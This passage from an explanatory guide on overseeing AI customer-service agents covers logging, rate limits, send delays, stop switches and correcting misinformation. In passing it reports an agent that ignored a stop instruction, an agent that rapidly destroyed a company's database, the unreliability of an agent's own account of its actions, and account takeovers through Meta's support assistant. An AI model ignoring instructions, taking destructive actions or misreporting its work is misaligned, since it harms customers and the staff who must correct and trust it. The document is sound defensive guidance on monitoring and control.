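Once an agent works mostly without review, the company depends on its records. For each output, the retailer's log should contain the full prompt, including any documents the software retrieved, the model version, the tool calls and their results, the filter's scores, the recipient, and the rule or person that allowed the message. Without the retrieved documents, nobody can tell whether the model invented a 90-day return period or copied it from an old policy.

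Software outside the agent should write the log, because the agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. The log will contain customers' private data, so the retailer should restrict who can read it and set a date for deletion. But deleting logs too early can destroy evidence of how a breach began. The breach of Meta's support assistant lasted about six weeks, so 30 days of logs would not have covered its beginning.

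A rate limit caps how often something can happen in a given period. Besides limiting refunds, the retailer could limit how many emails one address can send to the agent, how many failed order lookups that address can cause, and how many new recipients the agent can write to in an hour. Each limit slows an attacker trying one wording after another. Reaching a limit should also alert an employee.

Choosing what to count is harder than setting the limit. On a service as large as Instagram, the takeovers through Meta's assistant could easily have gone unnoticed in a count of all password resets. Counting only the resets that came after someone added a new email address in the same chat would probably have revealed more.

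A sending delay gives people time to act on an alert. If an agent sends 10,000 emails evenly through the day and the mail software holds each one for ten minutes, about 70 are waiting at any moment. An employee who notices a problem can cancel those, but not the ones already sent. Customers would hardly notice a ten-minute wait for an email, but such a delay wouldn't work in live chat, so the agent needs stricter limits on what it may promise there.

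A stop switch lets an employee halt the agent's output at once. It should act directly on the mail and payment software rather than through instructions to the agent, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction, as Summer Yue's did. The switch should also cancel queued messages, withdraw the agent's access tokens and send waiting customers to staff. With separate switches for refunds and replies, the retailer could stop refunds and still answer questions about delivery dates.

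Even a good switch would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database. An action that fast and damaging needs a delay or an approval before it starts. For slower problems, night staff need the authority to use the switch without first finding a manager, and they should practise using it.

### Correcting what customers were told

Suppose an outdated document gets into the retailer's search system on Monday, and the agent starts telling customers they have 90 days to return furniture, when the real limit is 30. On Thursday a customer quotes the 90 days to an employee, who realises it is wrong.

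The retailer should first remove the document and hold any replies about returns. It can then search the log for every message whose prompt contained that document, because searching for "90 days" would miss replies that gave the limit as "three months". Employees read the results and find 140 customers who received the wrong limit.

The retailer should send a correction to all 140, including those who haven't complained, since most of them have no reason to suspect a mistake. It should say what was wrong, give the correct limit and explain what it will do for anyone who bought furniture because of the longer period. After *Moffatt*, the retailer may have to honour the 90 days for those customers. Honouring them for everyone who received the wrong answer before buying could well cost less than arguing each case.

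An employee should write or at least approve the correction, because the agent that made the mistake could make another. An apology can also do further damage, as the second email to Zoho did.

If the agent sent one customer's address to another, the retailer can ask the recipient to delete it, but should also tell the affected customer and check whether it is legally required to notify a regulator. A mistaken order to a supplier has to be corrected in the supplier's system as well as by email, because the supplier's software may already have reserved the stock or booked a lorry.

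The retailer should then add the faulty replies to the tests for its filters. If the filter that checks claims against documents approved the 90-day limit because it matched the old policy, a stricter threshold would not help. The retailer would need to give each policy an expiry date and make the search system ignore expired policies.
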